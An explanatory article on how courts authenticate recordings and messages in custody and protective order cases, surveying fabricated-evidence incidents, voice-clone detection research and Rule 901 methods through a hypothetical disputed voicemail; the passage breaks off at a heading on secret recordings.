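# Authenticating audio and video evidence in custody and protective order cases

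## How custody and protective order hearings decide facts

Authenticating a recording means showing a court that it is what the person offering it says it is, for example that the voice on a voicemail is the father's or that a video of an argument in the kitchen shows what happened there. In a custody case, a judge decides where a child lives and who makes decisions about the child's health and schooling. In a protective order case (many states call the order a restraining or protection order), a judge decides whether to forbid one person from contacting or abusing another. Much of the conduct at issue in these cases happens at home with nobody else present, so a phone recording may be the only evidence apart from the two parties' own accounts. Generative AI, which is software that produces new sound, images and video, now lets almost anyone make a convincing fake recording. A person caught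 on a genuine recording can also now claim that AI faked it.

In nearly all of these cases, a judge, or a commissioner acting as one, decides the facts without a jury. The main American exception is Texas, where a parent can ask a jury to decide which parent the child will live with. The lack of a jury matters for recordings because many evidence rules exist to keep unreliable material from jurors, but a judge who excludes a recording has usually already heard it.

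### From petition to protective order

A protective order case starts with a petition, often accompanied by a request for an ex parte order, a temporary order that a judge makes after hearing only the person who asks for it. In California, one form covers both the temporary and long-term orders. The judge must rule on the temporary order the day the request arrives, or the next court day if it arrives late, according to the *Judges Guide to Restraining Orders* (2023) from the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts. Public.law's *Family Code section 6300* requires "reasonable proof of a past act or acts of abuse", and the applicant's own sworn statement alone can be enough. The judge cannot refuse the order just because the other party had no notice, since warning an abusive partner about the request can put the applicant in danger. As a result, when the applicant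 attaches a recording, the judge rules before anyone on the other side has listened to it.

Public.law's *Family Code section 242* requires a hearing within 21 days, or 25 for good cause, whether or not the judge grants the temporary order. A judge who refuses the order has to give reasons, and the applicant may then drop the hearing and file again later, under Public.law's *Family Code section 6320.5*. The respondent, the person the order would restrain, should receive the papers at least five days before the hearing and can have one postponement as of right. Under Public.law's *Family Code section 245*, a temporary order stays in force until the end of the postponed hearing unless the judge changes it, so a respondent who postpones to have a recording examined usually remains under the order in the meantime.

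The standard of proof is higher at the hearing, where the applicant must show that past abuse more likely than not occurred, although one witness, even the applicant, can still be enough. An order can last five years. A California judge who finds that a parent committed domestic violence may not give that parent sole or joint custody unless the parent overcomes a legal presumption against it. Custody orders that the judge makes in the restraining order case remain in effect after the restraining order ends.

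Washington's process is faster and relies more on written documents. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.105.305 Ex parte temporary protection orders* (RCW is the Revised Code of Washington, the state's statutes) lets a court grant a temporary order if the petition and any other evidence appear to show the reported conduct, and the petitioner alleges that waiting could cause serious immediate harm or irreparable injury. The full hearing takes place within 14 days of filing, with extensions in some circumstances. A judge who refuses the temporary order must explain why in writing, and must still set a hearing unless the petition's allegations, even if true, would not justify any order.

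The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.105.200 Hearings* governs that full hearing. The judge can decide on the sworn petition, further sworn statements and any testimony the two parties choose to give in person. Other witnesses may testify live only if the judge finds their testimony necessary and material. The statute also discourages discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing, through which a respondent might obtain an original file or the phone that made it. A party who wants discovery must show good cause in a written motion six court days before the hearing. But the respondent can receive the papers as late as five court days before the hearing, according to the Washington Courts' *DVPO Tip Sheet* (2022), a summary of the law on domestic violence protection orders. A respondent who receives them on the last permitted day has therefore already missed the deadline to request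 the original, and depends on the judge to postpone the hearing.

Washington uses the same standard of proof as California at this stage. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.105.225 Grant of order, denial of order, and improper grounds* requires a judge who finds it more likely than not that the domestic violence happened to issue the order, normally for a year or longer. A judge who denies the order must explain why in writing and tell the parties they can seek reconsideration or appeal.

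### From temporary custody to trial and after

Custody cases move more slowly. *How temporary custody orders work in California* (Gower, 2026), written for a law firm's readers, explains that a parent who wants an order while the case is pending files a request, goes to mediation with the other parent and then attends a hearing. The temporary order lasts until an agreement, a judgment or a further order replaces it, and Gower notes that it often influences the final outcome. The legal test throughout is the child's best interests. Applying it means making a judgment about the child's future based on findings about the past, and a recording can settle some of the facts in dispute, such as whether a parent made a threat or came to a handover drunk.

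A California judge can also change an existing custody order without hearing from the other parent, but only on a showing of immediate harm to the child or immediate risk that someone will take the child out of the state. Recent domestic violence counts as immediate harm. A judge could therefore move a child to another home based on a single recording, genuine or not, before the other parent knows the recording exists.

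If the parents do not settle, they go to trial, where each side testifies, calls witnesses, shows exhibits and cross-examines the other side's witnesses. California Courts, the state's court system, warns people without lawyers in *Present your case at a divorce trial* that they must also follow the Evidence Code. The judge often rules at the end of the trial, though a decision can take days or weeks, and the final order replaces the temporary ones. Either parent can ask for a change later, but must show a significant and continuing change in circumstances affecting the child, according to *Temporary vs Permanent Child Custody Orders in California*, a page from the law firm Provinziano. The parent with the better terms at judgment therefore has an advantage in any later dispute.

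Protective order and custody cases can affect each other. At an evidentiary hearing on custody, a California judge must first decide whether the alleged abuse occurred, because the answer changes the law that applies. A voicemail first submitted in a hurried protective order case can therefore become decisive evidence in the custody case.

### What the evidence terms mean

The party who offers an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party who contests it is the opponent. The proponent must first authenticate the item by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. In an example from California Courts, a witness who knows a car says that a photo shows it accurately.

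Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in some form, sets a low bar for authentication. Under its sufficiency standard, a party needs only enough evidence that a reasonable person could find the item genuine. Suppose a father testifies that he lived with his former wife for ten years and that the voice on the voicemail is hers. A reasonable person could believe him, so the voicemail meets the standard even if the judge has doubts.

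Admissibility is the wider question of whether the court may consider the item. A judge may have to exclude even a genuine recording of a neighbour saying "he hit the boy" because it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Weight is how much an item counts once it is admitted. A judge might admit a twelve-second clip of a mother shouting but give it almost no weight because it starts in the middle of the argument.

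The judge makes the final decision on a disputed fact by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the fact is proved if it is more likely than not. If one party testifies that the other slapped them, the other denies it under oath, and the judge finds the first account slightly more believable, the slap is proved. The Northwest Justice Project's *Prove your Protection Order or family law case*, a legal aid guide for Washington, notes that many protection order cases depend on credibility in this way. A recording can therefore be admitted and still not be enough to prove anything. When there is no jury, the same judge decides both questions and has to keep them separate.

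### Where the evidence rules relax

Many family hearings do not apply the evidence rules in full. In Washington's protection order cases, the rules "need not be applied", except those on privileges (such as the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer) and certain limits on evidence about sexual history and similar matters. Both the hearing statute and a court rule, the Washington Courts' *ER 1101 Applicability of Rules*, contain this exemption. In a case where a father wanted to question his daughter about her sworn statement, the Washington Supreme Court (2006) accepted that a judge could consider hearsay and that the protection order statute of the time gave no right to cross-examine. Judges now decide case by case whether cross-examination is necessary.

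The wording is permissive, so a Washington judge may still insist on authentication. A judge may also play an unauthenticated recording and weigh it with that doubt in mind. The Northwest Justice Project tells readers to expect evidence admitted only under the looser rules to be less persuasive. It also points out that judges must apply the rules of evidence strictly in ordinary family law cases. The same voicemail could therefore be admitted in a couple's protection order case and excluded from their custody trial.

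Some states also let parents choose a looser custody trial. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, counts eight states with informal family trials in *Simplifying Divorce with Informal Domestic Relations Trials*: Alaska, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Utah and Washington. Usually both parties have to agree. But in Montana the informal trial is the default when either party has no lawyer, and in one Iowa district it is the default when neither party has a lawyer. In both places, parties can opt out.

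Under *Alaska R. Civ. P. 16.2*, a judge may admit any relevant and material evidence, even if the formal rules would exclude it. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Rule 707. Informal Trial* (2021), the parties waive the evidence rules, and the court decides how much weight to give each document. The Washington Courts' *GR 40 Informal Family Law Trials* goes further than either, because the court "shall receive and admit" the exhibits that the parties offer. Parties cannot be cross-examined unless the court permits it, and they give up any appeal over the admission of evidence under the informal process, though they can appeal the final decision.

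An informal trial under GR 40 is a poor setting for judging a suspect recording, but the rule provides some safeguards. The judge can order the parties to add to the record, which could include the original file. Each party can have an expert questioned under oath. A party who agreed to the informal process can ask to leave it at any time before the ruling. According to IAALS, evaluations in Idaho and Oregon both recommended against using informal trials for cases with significant and complex issues, and a serious dispute over whether a recording is fake seems to be such an issue.

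In Australia, section 69ZT of the Family Law Act 1975 sets aside large parts of the Evidence Act 1995 in every child-related case, with no need for consent. The excluded rules include those on hearsay, opinion and character and most of those on documents. The judge gives the admitted evidence whatever weight seems fit, and can apply the excluded rules only in exceptional circumstances. Evidence must still be relevant, and a fabricated recording is hardly relevant to what a parent did. England and Wales made a narrower change with the Children (Admissibility of Hearsay Evidence) Order 1993, which lets courts admit evidence connected with a child's upbringing, maintenance or welfare despite any rule against hearsay. The order removes one ground for excluding a recording but does not settle whether the recording is genuine.

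### Kinds of fabrication, and two ways to be wrong

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with generative AI to show something that did not happen. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's speech to produce new sentences in that voice, from either typed text or someone else's speech. Face replacement puts one person's face onto another person in existing footage, matching the expressions and movements frame by frame. In fully synthetic video, software generates the whole scene from a written description or a still picture. Ordinary editing without AI, such as cutting the provocation out of an argument, splicing two calls together or putting a false date on a real clip, does not produce a deepfake but can mislead a judge just as badly.

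If a court believes a fake recording, it may bar an innocent parent from seeing their child, and the child may go to live with the person who made the fake. Rejecting a genuine recording leaves an abused person without protection, and the child may end up in the abuser's care with a court finding in the abuser's favour.

Both errors have happened without AI. *Divorce Attorneys Struggle with Faked Cell Phone Evidence in Court* (Nelson, 2020) describes two cases second-hand, from reports by the legal news site Law.com; Nelson runs a digital forensics company. In one case, a wife saved another person's number under her husband's name, had that person text her threats, and printed the messages. A court had given the husband custody of the children because of violence in her home, but a temporary order let her take them back. The hearing was delayed by almost four months, during which he did not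 see them, until his phone bill showed that he had not sent the threats. In the other case, a mother without a lawyer filed sexual photos of the father that she had found on their five-year-old's iPad. The family court decided, without evidence, that someone had faked them, and sent the children to live with him. Six months later, a forensic examiner established that the photos had synced automatically from his iCloud account.

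The standard of proof affects which of these errors is more likely. A court that issues an ex parte order on thin proof takes a greater risk of believing a fake, on the theory that the order will last only a few weeks and that refusing a person in real danger could be far worse. That choice is defensible when the full hearing happens on time, but much harder to defend when the hearing is delayed by months, as it was for the husband with the phone bill.

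## Fabricated recordings and messages in family cases: what is known

Only a few cases of fabricated evidence in family courts are publicly documented, and for most of them the only account comes from one of the parties or that party's lawyer. Most of the cases involved simple editing or relabelling, although journalists and lawyers often describe the best-known ones as deepfakes.

### A doctored phone call in Britain

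A mother in a British custody dispute produced a recording in which the children's father made violent threats against her over the phone. The father lived in Dubai, and his lawyer there, Byron James, later described the case to journalists. According to Ryan, in *'Deepfake' audio evidence used in UK court to discredit Dubai dad*, the mother was already refusing to let the father see the children, saying he was dangerous, and she offered the recording to justify this. Western Independent's *Evidence in deep trouble?* (2023), a later retelling, adds that the father admitted the voice was his but insisted he had never made the threats.

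Both could be true because the mother had started with a real call. James's team obtained the original audio file and studied its metadata, the information stored with a file, such as the time of recording. They could show that the recording had been edited after the call and which parts had changed. James said the mother had used software and online tutorials to add words his client had not said. Anyone who knew the father could honestly have identified his voice, so the most obvious check on a phone recording would have supported the fake.

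Ryan understood that the court had dismissed the recording as fake and that the wider case was continuing. The hearing was private, as the law required, and went unreported, so almost everything outsiders know comes from James, the lawyer for the side that benefited. His account is specific and contains nothing implausible, but there is no public judgment or expert report to check it against.

James's published remarks do not establish whether the mother used AI. She may have cloned the father's voice to add words he had not said, or she may only have cut and rearranged what he really said. Laver, the editor of *Solicitors Journal*, summarised an interview that James gave to *The Telegraph* as describing "voice forging software". James also told the newspaper that, with enough material, a person could now create audio or video of anyone saying anything. That was a general warning about the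 technology, though it could easily be mistaken for a description of this case.

### Text messages in Florida

The most widely reported American incident is a criminal case involving former partners. In November 2024 Melissa Sims called the police to her Florida home during an argument with her boyfriend. She said that he slapped and scratched himself before officers arrived (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026, *'No one verified the evidence'*). He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, according to a sheriff's report cited by WFTV, an Orlando television station. Police arrested her for battery, and a judge ordered her to have no contact with him. Officers later arrested her again because he had an insulting text message that appeared to be from her.

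Sims told Pradelli and Mettendorf that she spent two days in jail, but WFTV reports 24 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge of violating the order after eight months, and she was acquitted of the battery in December 2025. She told WFTV that phone company records had proved the messages false, and that a judge had doubted that anyone would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* reports that a Florida woman, almost certainly Sims, said the other side only ever had screenshots and nobody could show the text in its original form. Her former boyfriend told LaGrone that he had not created it.

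The arrest, the jail time and the dropped charge are well documented. The fabrication is less well documented, since prosecutors drop charges for many reasons and the acquittal concerned the alleged battery, not the text. The claim that AI was used has the least support, and it is Sims's own explanation. WFTV writes that investigators later found the evidence may have been fabricated, but neither WFTV nor the other reporters describe an examination that found AI in the screenshots. A text message screenshot can also be faked without AI.

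This case has also been misreported. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, an article for the National Center for State Courts, say Sims was arrested for violating a protective order, but the order was a condition of Sims's release on bond. Civil protective orders carry much the same danger, because violating one can also lead to arrest, and the proof might again be a screenshot.

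### A relabelled contact in California

The California wife made threatening texts appear to come from her husband by relabelling a contact, which required no special software. A phone displays whatever name its owner has given a number, so his name appeared at the top of the printed messages. Nelson adds that the couple had not lived together for several years, which might have made a sudden run of threats look odd to a judge who heard from both sides.

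After the phone bill exposed the fraud, the judge dismissed the restraining order case and apologised to the husband for the months he had lost with his children. She then restated the earlier custody orders but did not award him full custody, which Nelson found hard to understand.

Nelson's account is second-hand and gives no case name that would let anyone find the file. It is credible because the husband's lawyer showed the judge the bill, a record that neither spouse controlled. The account of the other case, in which a court took genuine iPad photos for fakes, is equally anonymous but is credible because of the forensic examiner's finding.

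### Cases with published judgments

The best-documented forgeries come from England, where judges publish some family judgments with the names removed. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, describes one such judgment from January 2020, *Z (A Child)*. A father with a history of cocaine use wanted more time with his child, and the court ordered three months of hair testing. The results were due on 1 September 2019 but did not arrive. His solicitor then said that the father would send the report himself, which was unusual because lawyers normally deal with the laboratory directly.

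The report that the father's solicitors eventually circulated showed no drugs. The mother was suspicious, and her solicitor contacted the laboratory, Cellmark, which said it had not written that report. The real one was positive for cocaine between late May and late June 2019. The father had altered it in Adobe Acrobat Pro, an ordinary PDF editor. He received a suspended prison sentence, and his contact with the child, which had progressed to visits in the community, returned to a supported setting. If the mother's solicitor had not called Cellmark, the child might have spent long unsupervised periods with a parent who was hiding drug use. The judge said that laboratories should in future send drug test reports straight to the court.

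Mrs Justice Arbuthnot (2024), in *[2024] EWHC 2008 (Fam)* heard a case in which a man asked for contact with twin sons who, he said, had been born in February 2021. The woman he named as their mother said that the twins had never existed. He produced recordings of many phone calls in which she and several other people talked about the children, along with ultrasound scans, photographs and WhatsApp messages.

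The recordings were technically genuine. The woman's witnesses agreed that the voices were theirs and that the calls took place on the dates he gave. She claimed that he had orchestrated what she said. One friend testified that he told her beforehand what to say and opened one call with the words "go for it". Arbuthnot found this explanation strange, but she did hear those words on a recording. If the woman's claim was true, an examiner could still have found nothing wrong with the files.

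The judge found that some of the man's other evidence, including WhatsApp messages, was "probably forged", according to AOL's *High Court judge decides whether children exist in 'perplexing' custody case*. She also found that the woman had at one time been pregnant, contrary to the woman's own account. The two sets of proceedings ran from March 2021 to July 2024, with a six-month gap, and much of that time went on working out which conversations, documents and people were real. A supposed midwife gave a written statement that the twins had been born but never appeared in court, and the hospital whose email domain she had used said she had never worked there.

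### What family lawyers and state judges say they see

Lawyers who handle these cases describe a growing problem, though their examples are mostly documents. Michelle O'Neil, a family lawyer in Dallas, told Fox Business' *Getting divorced?* in 2025 that courts were seeing a "real increase" in fake evidence, much of it made with AI, and that she now questions her own clients more closely about where their evidence comes from. She said judges mainly see AI used to fake documents such as bank records and drug tests. She had also heard from a judge about a falsified audio recording that put the other party in a bad light. It sounded so unconvincing that the judge excluded it and reprimanded the person who offered it. That story is third-hand and has no date or court attached.

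Fox Business supports O'Neil's impression by citing 900% annual growth in deepfake videos since 2019. That figure covers deepfakes in general, most of which are pornography posted online, and doesn't measure how many have been filed in court.

English practitioners report a similar pattern. *From Photoshop to deepfakes*, by the law firm Penningtons, says that most litigators will have met simple forgeries such as faked signatures, amended bank statements and selectively edited WhatsApp messages. It says more sophisticated fakes are now appearing, but its example seems to be James's phone call again. Ben Fearnley, a barrister, described a husband whose bank statements included a transaction on 31 September and who admitted the forgery under cross-examination. James said the phone call was the first doctored audio he had met in his career.

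Public comments from state and local judges tend to be less specific. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, told Pradelli and Mettendorf that the problem began several years ago with fake audio and now includes fake video and images. He was commenting on the Sims case, and he does not say in the interview how many such items he has handled or whether any came from family cases. Erica Yew, a California judge quoted by Heaton and colleagues, worries that someone could get a false vehicle title into official records and then obtain a certified copy. Her concern is reasonable, but it is about something that could happen, so it should not be counted as an incident.

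Heaton and colleagues say that AI-made evidence is currently an issue mainly where parties represent themselves. They may be right, but they give no count of such evidence. Their figures cover court filings with legal citations or quotations that AI invented, in more than 350 American cases for people without lawyers and more than 200 for legal professionals. Lawyers can filter out some bad evidence, but a client who lies well may still deceive them. The father in *Z* had solicitors, and they passed on his forged report, presumably in good faith.

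### AI and older methods

In the cases that are public, older methods are far more common than generative AI. The California wife relabelled a contact, the father in *Z* edited a PDF, and Fearnley's husband forged bank statements. The British mother edited a real call and may have added some synthetic speech. No court or examiner has published a finding that generative AI made the item in any of these family cases. The use of AI to make the Florida text remains an allegation, and O'Neil did not explain how the Texas tape was made.

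Confirmed AI fakes have appeared in other kinds of cases. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil suit, the plaintiffs submitted a video that the judge identified as a deepfake. LaGrone reports that a court in St. Petersburg, Florida, found a woman guilty over an AI-made photo of a man she had accused of burglary and rape, and that she admitted to police that she had lied. Someone willing to fabricate evidence in cases like these could presumably do the same to a former spouse. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) found no reported Canadian civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence as of October 2026. Most of the Canadian cases so far are criminal ones in which someone claimed that real evidence was fake.

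It is doubtful how far this pattern will hold, partly because most of the detailed family cases date from 2019 and 2020, when a convincing voice clone took more skill and effort. Heaton and colleagues describe the *Mendones* video as primitive, and say that anyone with a cheap subscription can now make a better one in moments. A parent who would have used an audio editor in 2019 could now use one of these easier tools instead.

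AI recordings may also seem rarer than they are partly because they are harder to expose. A phone bill contradicted the California messages, the laboratory disowned the drug test, and the original file revealed the British edits. In each case somebody held a separate record that the forger had not altered. A supposed kitchen argument in a cloned voice has no phone bill or laboratory to check it against. The fakes that get caught are therefore likely to be those that leave a trail elsewhere, as older methods such as false text messages and altered reports do.

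### Why nobody can count them

Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects, so the reported cases reveal little about the rest. This is the most serious obstacle to counting fabrications, and better record-keeping cannot remove it. Mach mentions hundreds of Canadian cases of AI-invented citations since early 2024, but no civil rulings on deepfake evidence. The difference is at least partly because citations are easier to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly find out that a cited case does not exist, but there is no such database for what a parent said on the phone.

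Many suspected fakes also never get a proper examination. O'Neil notes that the person who challenges a recording may have to pay a forensic expert, and that some cannot afford one. If a parent gives up the challenge and settles on worse terms, or the other parent quietly withdraws the recording, the case ends without a ruling on it.

When a judge does rule, the ruling may be hard to find. American trial judges often decide family cases from the bench or in short, unpublished orders, and a court may seal the file to protect the child. The British phone call became public only because a lawyer talked about it. Published judgments come disproportionately from higher courts and from unusual cases, such as the one involving a search for twins who may not have existed.

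Errors can also make a count too high. One incident can look like several when outlets report it with different details, as they have with the British call and the Florida text. A count might also include unproven accusations, or even genuine evidence that a court wrongly rejected, as happened with the iPad photos.

Surveys of judges avoid some of these problems, but they measure only what judges notice. *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, from Esquire Deposition Solutions, reports a federal survey in which 15 of 931 judges had seen a litigant challenge audio or video as a deepfake. Federal courts seldom hear custody disputes, so asking state family judges the same question would be more useful, though it would still count challenges rather than actual fakes.

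### The case for a register

The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, includes the Florida case. Its *Melissa Sims* entry rests on a single report and qualifies nearly every detail with words like "reportedly". That is a fair way to record a news story, but it doesn't establish what happened. A database of AI incidents is also the wrong place to look for a relabelled contact or an altered drug test, which can do as much damage in a custody case as a cloned voice.

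Court systems could keep their own register. Whenever a party disputed the authenticity of a recording or message in a family case, the court would log the kind of item, the alleged method of fabrication, the evidence that settled the question, and the judge's ruling. The register would need to include failed objections, because otherwise nobody could tell whether fakes or false claims of fakery are the bigger problem. It should also allow corrections, since a finding may later prove wrong. The English judgments suggest that courts can publish such details without naming the family, but in a small town the facts alone may identify people, so an entry might have to be vaguer than a judgment.

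Such a register would miss every fake that fooled the court and every case that settled before a ruling. It would also add work for clerks, whom courts are often short of. But it would replace a handful of retold anecdotes with a record of what judges decided. It would also show which checks had exposed the fakes, and that may be more useful than the rulings to a judge who has fifteen minutes to consider a disputed voicemail.

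## Getting a recording admitted

Parent A and Parent B have separated, and a court must decide where their child will live and whether to grant A a protective order against B. A offers a 40-second voicemail in which a voice very much like B's threatens to come to the house and hurt A. A says B left it on a Tuesday night after they argued by text about the weekend handover. A's phone lists the call under B's number. B denies leaving the voicemail and says someone cloned the voice.

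To get the voicemail admitted, A only has to offer enough evidence that a reasonable person could believe B was the speaker. A does not have to disprove the cloning. The usual ways of showing who was speaking long predate voice cloning.

### The test A has to meet

Rule 901(a), in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), applies the sufficiency standard to whatever the proponent says the item is, so the evidence A needs depends on what A claims. A can easily prove that a message arrived on A's phone, but that alone has little bearing on B's conduct. To use the message against B, A has to claim that B is the speaker and offer evidence of that. The drafting committee's notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), treat authentication as part of relevance because a phone call from an unidentified person may prove nothing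 about anyone in the case.

The federal rules bind federal courts, so a family court applies its own state's version. California's is close to the federal text. Section 1400 defines authentication as evidence "sufficient to sustain a finding" that a writing is what its proponent claims (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025). According to *It's on My Phone*, a handout by Ratekin and Lucky (2015) on the California courts' website, section 1401 requires authentication before a court receives a writing, and section 250 defines "writing" to include recorded sounds, so the voicemail counts as one.

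B's denial does not change the test. In *People v. Frisch* (2014), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, a California appeal court held that a writing is admissible if the evidence would support a finding that it is authentic. Conflicting inferences about its authenticity affect its weight. B's claim that the voice was cloned creates such a conflict, so the judge would admit the voicemail and then decide how far to believe it. A draft federal amendment, Rule 901(c), would require more from A if B could support the claim, but it is not in force.

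Even after authenticating the voicemail, A needs an answer to a hearsay objection, because the voicemail is an out-of-court statement. Under California Evidence Code section 1220, the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when the other side offers it against that party. This exception applies only if B is the speaker, so admission still depends on identifying the voice as B's.

### Proving that B is the speaker

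Rule 901(b) gives an incomplete list of ten examples of sufficient evidence. Five could help A, who can combine them.

Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that an item is what the proponent claims. A would testify to owning the phone, finding the message on Wednesday morning, and hearing the same message played in court. That is first-hand evidence that the message reached the phone and that A has not changed it. But A did not see B speak and knows only what came out of the phone, whereas a witness who filmed an argument could describe the argument itself. A's testimony would be honest even if a third person had played a cloned voice into A's mailbox. If A made the fake, the only protections are the oath and cross-examination. Before voice cloning, a lying witness needed a good mimic or some editing skill to produce a recording that matched the lie.

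Rule 901(b)(5) lets anyone who knows B's voice identify it. The witness needs only to have heard B speak in circumstances that connect the voice with B, even if that was after the disputed call, according to the committee's notes. A could identify the voice from their years together, and so could A's sister or a teacher who has talked to B at the school gate.

Cloning damages voice identification by a witness more than any other method of authentication, because a good clone can lead an honest witness to give the wrong answer. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener answered yes 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone,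 compared with 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. A second group of 300 judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and was right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

Listeners did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Their average accuracy was below chance, and they often mistook human recordings for artificial ones. That mistake could hurt A if a judge doubts a genuine voicemail because B sounds flat or strange in it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and concludes that unaided listening is not reliable enough under realistic conditions.

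The listeners in the Barrington experiments did not know the speakers, whereas A knows B well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a 2025 study that also used unfamiliar voices, raises the possibility that a clone that fools strangers would be less convincing to a partner or close friend. That seems plausible, but at least one case suggests otherwise. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, describe a recording from 2023 in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist remarks. Angry parents and teachers, some of whom must have known his voice, forced the school to put him on leave. It took months to establish that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI. Grossman and Grimm add that old giveaways, such as a flat tone or odd crackling, have become too subtle for most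 people to notice.

Courts still let a witness authenticate a recording by recognizing the speaker's voice. In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defendant argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake, and the prosecution proposed having a witness who knew his voice identify it. "That's probably enough to get it in," the judge replied, according to Mitchell, a law student who has surveyed such disputes. Mitchell doubts that this is enough scrutiny now that anyone can fake a voice. The doubt is fair, but it is a criticism of Rule 901(b)(5), which the judge seems to have applied as written.

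Rule 901(b)(4) lets A rely on the message's contents and the circumstances around it. The committee's notes give as examples a speaker who knows facts peculiar to one person and a letter that replies to an earlier one. California has a section for each. If the voice on the voicemail uses a family nickname for the child and complains about a text that A sent that evening, A would produce the text with its timestamp and testify that few people know the nickname.

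When the parties are former partners, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because A knows the nickname and the text as well as B does, and a person using voice cloning software can type in any words they like. A needs the voicemail to mention a fact that B knew and A did not. If the voice complained that police had stopped B's car an hour earlier, and police records confirmed it, a forger would have had trouble writing that line. Under California's section 1414, A can also authenticate the voicemail with evidence that B admitted it was genuine or acted as if it were. A text from B the next morning apologising for "what I said on the phone" would be strong evidence, if the text itself is real.

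The telephone example, Rule 901(b)(6), applies when a witness calls a number assigned to a particular person and the circumstances show that this person answered. It would help if A had called B and recorded the answer, but it does not cover a message that arrived on A's phone. For incoming calls, the committee's notes say that a caller's own statement of who they are, such as "it's me", is not enough on its own. A would testify that the phone displayed B's number, but this is weak evidence because callers can disguise their numbers and, as the California wife in Nelson's account showed, a phone's owner can put any name on a contact. A phone company record of a call from B's line to A's that night, lasting about a minute, would be much better, because cloning a voice does not create such a record. But the record would not show what the caller said, and the mother in the British case had started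 with a real call.

Finally, Rule 901(b)(9) allows evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. A would explain that the voicemail service records callers after a tone and stamps the time, and that it has always done so correctly. The system would store a cloned voice as accurately as a real one, so this evidence supports the date of the message but not the identity of the speaker. The method is more useful for, for example, doorbell camera footage of a visit while nobody was home, since no witness can describe the event.

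Few litigants seem to depend on Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, almost all of them about devices such as phones and computers. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two. Thirteen opinions also mentioned a witness with knowledge, so A probably loses little by testifying and supporting that testimony with metadata, a file hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) or a certificate.

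### Copies and partial clips

A party will usually bring a copy to court, such as an exported audio file or a recording made by playing the original on one phone and recording it with another. Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove what a recording contains, but Rule 1003 allows a duplicate on the same terms unless there is "a genuine question" about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to use the copy.

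B's claim of cloning raises a question about the original's authenticity. The rule does not define how much B must offer to make that question genuine. A bare denial may not be enough, while a phone bill showing no call to A that night surely would be. If the judge agrees with B, A has to produce the message as the phone or the phone company stored it. B, and any expert B can afford, can then examine the source instead of only a copy, which is how James's team found the edits in the British call. Fakes can still get into court, because a fake also has an original file.

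If the original no longer exists and A did not destroy it in bad faith, A could still use a copy, or other evidence of what the message said, under Rule 1004. Under California's section 1521, copies are easier to admit at the start, but a judge must exclude one if there is a genuine dispute about important terms and justice requires it, or if admitting it would be unfair. California's section 1402 also requires a party who offers a writing that has been altered, or appears to have been, in a part that matters to the dispute to account for the change. A parent who trims the first ten seconds of a recording to save the judge's time may therefore have to explain the cut.

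If A trims the recording, B can also ask for the rest. Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. Since a 2023 amendment, B can do this even over a hearsay objection. If A plays only the 12 seconds containing the threat, B can insist on all 40, and perhaps on the texts that came before. The rule doesn't help with anything that was never recorded, so if a parent starts filming halfway through an argument, the other parent can only testify about how it began.

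### A protective order appeal in Arizona

The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Overfield v. Sungulyan* (2024) involved a recording much like A's, although the dispute was about its date and nobody alleged a deepfake. In August 2023, a father asked for a protective order against his child's mother, and the trial court issued one the same day without hearing from her. At the later hearing, the judge admitted four exhibits, including text messages, screenshots and a recording of a phone call in which the mother threatened to have him killed.

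The mother testified that the recording was from "2015 possibly". The father said it was from 24 June 2023. The date mattered because Arizona's test requires domestic violence within the past year or a risk of it in the future. The judge had told the father to supply the recording's metadata, which would have shown the date, but he did not. A second witness testified that she was present and heard the call on the date he gave. The judge found the two parents "equally credible" and said that her testimony put the case "over 51 percent".

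The appeal court upheld the order. That result is legally unsurprising, because Arizona's protective order rules allow but do not require a judge to exclude unreliable evidence, and appeal judges defer to the trial judge on credibility. But the metadata might have settled an eight-year disagreement in a few minutes, and when a judge asks for metadata and then rules without it, the next party has little reason to bring it.

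The mother also complained that she could not hear the recording when it played at the hearing. The appeal court answered that the father had recited its words beforehand. That might be good enough when the only dispute is over a date, but not in B's case, because B needs to hear the voice, the pauses and the background noise to say what is wrong with them.

The decision is not precedent, even in Arizona. The practical point for A is that testimony got the recording admitted and a second person's testimony won the case.

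### Secret recordings

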